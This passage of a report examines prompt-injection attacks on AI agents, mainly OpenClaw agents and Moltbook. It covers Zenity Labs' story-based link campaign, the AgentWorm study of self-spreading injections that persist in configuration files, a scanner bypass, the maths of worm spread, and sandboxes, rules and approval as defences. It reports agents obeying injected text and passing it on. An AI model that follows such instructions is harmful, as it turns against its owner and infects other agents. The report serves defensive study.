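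VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among the suspicious skills, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. ClawHub's three scanners, one of which looks for risky patterns in code and text, agreed on only 0.69% of skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the tools detect different risks and that a marketplace needs several of them.

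The difference between Koi's 12% and the later 0.3% may not be due to ClawHub's checks. Koi's researcher confirmed each finding, but the later labels are automated, and Koc and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how common malicious skills are. The marketplace had also grown more than twentyfold, so the malicious skills uploaded in February would have made up a smaller share of it even if ClawHub had removed none of them.

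ClawHub can scan only what people publish there. If a Moltbook post sends an agent to a skill file on an outside server, as Permiso's "skill fetch" account apparently did, the agent can install the skill without any of these checks.

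## Whether agents obey, and how an attack can pass from one agent to the next

Counting malicious posts and skills does not show how many agents act on them. Zenity Labs tested this on Moltbook by posting a harmless request and recording the responses. Other researchers built closed networks of agents, where they could inspect every machine after an attack.

### A harmless link on Moltbook

Zenity Labs tried to get agents to open a link to a page that recorded each visitor's internet address. Its first post, a handwritten injection, drew five upvotes, several comments and some visits. When the researchers reposted it, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because the post was a duplicate. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

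To find out what worked, Zenity Labs saved a copy of Moltbook's "new" feed on its own server, replaced one post with a test post, and had its agents read the copy. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. They mostly ignored simple injections, skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for engagement, and responded less to languages other than English. Posts written as stories did much better, especially if they ended with an open question or discussed agent settings, heartbeats and skills. Zenity Labs published no rates for these tests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

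The researchers then ran several Moltbook accounts that posted varied stories about a project to connect agents. Each story included the tracked link in its text, and the researchers upvoted their own posts. In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

Zenity Labs describes this as manipulating over 1,000 agents, but the number of addresses may differ from the number of agents. Several agents on the same network can share an address, one agent can appear under several addresses if its connection changes, and people and web crawlers can also open a link. In the same article, Zenity Labs says it observed "hundreds" of active agents and calls its measurement a lower bound, partly because new posts left the feed within five to ten minutes. It could not count how many agents read the posts, so the attack success rate is unknown.

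Opening a link is also a much smaller step than sending money or running a program. An agent that browses the web for its owner opens links routinely, and an interesting story gives it a reason to open another. But the linked page then enters the agent's context, and an attacker could put the real payload there.

Tenable's researcher made more demanding requests, in posts that asked agents for details about their computers or told them to run a command. The posts had "minimal success", though they did draw out some information. The researcher saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk, but one person reading public posts could easily have missed quiet thefts. The weak response to the posts is consistent with Zenity Labs' tests, in which agents ignored blunt instructions and responded to stories.

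Other accounts republished variations of Zenity Labs' posts. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that agents did this independently, but people can dictate what an agent posts. Zenity Labs also doesn't say whether the copies kept the tracked link, without which they would have spread the story but not the request.

### AgentWorm

A self-spreading attack, or worm, is an injected instruction that makes an agent pass the same instruction to other agents. Morris II (2024), an early demonstration, spread between simple AI email assistants. When an assistant retrieved a poisoned email to help it write a message, it copied the malicious instruction into its own output. The attack lasted only as long as assistants kept retrieving the email.

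Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a more persistent attack against OpenClaw. It has three phases:

1. The agent saves the attacker's instruction in its main configuration file.
2. The agent carries out the instruction each time it restarts, because OpenClaw loads that file as part of the agent's standing instructions.
3. The agent passes the instruction to other agents during ordinary conversation.

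The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, not on Moltbook, and connected them through a simulated message channel. The attack arrived by one of three routes: a link to a web page, a malicious skill, or the full instruction in a message. Its payload collected information about the machine, wasted computing resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker's server. The researchers tested five models and ran each combination of model, route and payload 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed all three phases.

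| Model | Web page | Skill | Message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The 82% for skills may overstate how often that route would work. The researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the figure seems to measure what agents did with a malicious skill already on the machine, not whether they would have installed it.

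The overall 63% also depends on persistence, since the attacking agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and try three times. The success rate on the first attempt averaged 46% across the five models. Retries raised it from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5.

Agents never removed the instruction once they had saved it. In a separate test, it was still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 infections. Some agents also spread the attack without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the payload in 48% of trials but passed the instruction on in 55%, because it sometimes refused to run the harmful command but still followed the saved rule about messaging other agents.

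The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skill files, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through messages. Skill files and web pages stay the same however many agents share them, but an agent may reword a message when passing it on. Over several hops, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer. These tests appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and its most compliant, so chains among other models might be shorter.

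Hermes Agent, a separate agent program, scans skills before installation and loads their full text only when needed. Its scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers rewrote the payloads to get past the scanner, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### When an attack grows

An agent infected by a worm infects *n* × *p* new agents on average, where *n* is the number of uninfected agents it reaches and *p* is the probability that each one obeys and passes the attack on. The attack grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

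Suppose each infected agent reaches five peers. With *p* = 0.63, AgentWorm's overall success rate, each agent infects an average of 3.15 peers, so one infection leads to about 10 new ones in the second round and 31 in the third. With *p* = 0.01, each agent infects an average of 0.05 peers, and the attack will probably stop at once. For the attack to grow at that rate, each infected agent would have to reach more than 100 peers, compared with two at 0.63.

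A popular Moltbook post could reach far more than 100 agents, so a worm might spread there even with a low success rate. But AgentWorm's 63% should not be applied to the audience of a popular post, because it comes from agents that could press a single target repeatedly in a quiet channel. An attacker usually has one chance to persuade each reader of a post, which competes with everything else in the feed.

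Moltbook's design also limits how many agents a new post reaches. If a post stays in the "new" feed for five to ten minutes and an agent checks every 30 minutes, the agent has between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of seeing it there. Accounts that repeat a malicious post word for word also risk suspension under Moltbook's rule against duplicates. Rewording the post avoids the rule but can weaken the instruction, as happened in AgentWorm's message chains. A link avoids both problems, since the story can change from post to post while the linked page stays the same. Zenity Labs' campaign used this method, though its researchers wrote the story templates themselves.

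Zhang, Wei and colleagues projected the spread of their worm through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per round. Even if owners cleaned half the infected agents in every round, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected, depending on the model. The researchers assumed that success rates from the test network hold everywhere, but they expect slower spread in practice because real channels are busier, some owners change the default settings, and people may notice a strange request to edit a configuration file.

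### Group chats, private messages and delegated tasks

Agents also read one another's text outside Moltbook. OpenClaw connects to more than 50 messaging platforms, and in a group chat an agent may see messages from other people's agents alongside its owner's. A small chat reaches fewer agents than Moltbook's feed, but its messages are harder to miss and an attacker can follow up. In these respects, small chats and Moltbook's private messages are closer to AgentWorm's test network than the feed is. Tenable's researcher thought private messages were probably the riskiest place for injections, even though they require approval.

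*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) treats communication between agents and across channels as a separate class of threat, which includes tampering with messages as they pass between channels. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) points out that an instruction arriving through one channel can also cause harm in another, because the attacker may inherit all of the agent's permissions.

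*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own security testers found that an injection can spread from one agent to the next. In tests with simulated tools, some payloads made GPT agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into email replies, files and Slack posts. Cross gives no success rate, but the finding confirms that the mechanism is not specific to OpenClaw.

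Protocols that let one agent delegate a task to another are also vulnerable, because both the request and the result can carry an injection. The agent doing the task is supposed to act on the request, and the agent that delegated it is supposed to use the result. A protocol can verify which agent sent a message, but that agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Cross notes that the receiving agent has no reliable way to check whether another agent's output is free of injections.

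Agents might also trust a peer more than a web page, which would make these channels more dangerous. The evidence in AgentWorm is mixed. Across all models, instructions in a peer's message succeeded in 55% of trials and instructions on a web page in 51%. The whole difference comes from Minimax-M2.5, which obeyed messages in 96% of trials and web pages in 66%. The other four models obeyed messages as often as web pages or slightly less often. The comparison is imperfect because a peer recommended the web page, so both routes relied on some trust in another agent.

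### Sandboxes, written rules and human approval

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested OpenClaw's built-in protections on four of their five models. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox in these tests was a temporary container, and OpenClaw discarded any file changes when the session ended. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack completed each phase.

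| Protection | Instruction saved | Payload run at restart | Instruction passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the payloads but hardly affected the spread of the instruction. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool, so the agent could still save the instruction and send it to others. The 0% for restricted commands in the last column is misleading, because a payload that needed no blocked command could still work.

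The sandbox stopped this worm completely because the instruction never reached the real configuration file. It offers less protection against an attack that needs no saved file, because a sandboxed agent could still obey a post during a single session and reveal something it knows or upvote the attacker. The sandbox would also presumably discard useful edits, including the checklist entry that an agent adds when it joins Moltbook.

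Few owners seem to use these protections. The researchers collected public OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could read 82. Of these, none enabled the sandbox, three restricted commands, and 51 required authentication to connect to the agent. Authentication keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but the agent can still obey text it reads in a chat it has already joined. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical, and many of the files were templates, so the true rate of sandbox use could be higher.

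Written safety rules helped less than the sandbox. General advice to be careful with outside content lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat such content as data, not instructions, lowered it only to 53%. A specific ban on changing configuration files at outsiders' request lowered it to 37%. When the worm still succeeded, the agent had often read both the owner's rule and the attacker's instruction in the same file and followed the attacker's, which was more concrete.

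Human approval could stop a payment or a file deletion even after the model has accepted an injection, but there is no comparable measurement of how often it does. Zhang, Wei and colleagues found 14 reports on GitHub of failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, an owner who chose "always allow" for a harmless command unknowingly approved a program that can run any other command. Another owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and downgraded to avoid them. Frequent requests may lead owners to approve actions without reading them, so approval is probably most useful for a few actions that the owner can't undo.

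### Training models to resist

Developers have made newer models much harder to attack. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to invent prompt injections, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that one kind of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

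Indirect injections, the kind found in Moltbook posts, still succeed more often than direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks but only about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross reports a 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks for GPT-6 Sol, citing a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October system card, the safety report published with a model. The 3.77% and 2.87% figures may not come from the same test. If a worm succeeded 2.87% of the time, each infected agent would have to reach at least 35 peers for the attack to grow, compared with two at AgentWorm's 63% success rate. That would make it much harder for a worm to spread in a group chat, but a post on a public feed may still reach enough agents.

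Repeated attacks can also pose a higher risk, even when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Anthropic has since replaced this model, but the difference between the two environments shows how much a result can depend on an agent's tools.

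Newer models can be less resistant to prompt injection than older ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Resistance to indirect injection then improved in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

Outside testers can still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He accepted that training was making attacks much harder. But he still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible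 damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

These gains protect only agents that use the newer models. Zenity Labs could not tell which models Moltbook's agents ran on. In March 2026, four of the five models in the AgentWorm tests were among the ten most popular for OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An owner who chooses a cheaper or older model may therefore get much less resistance to injection than the latest system cards show.
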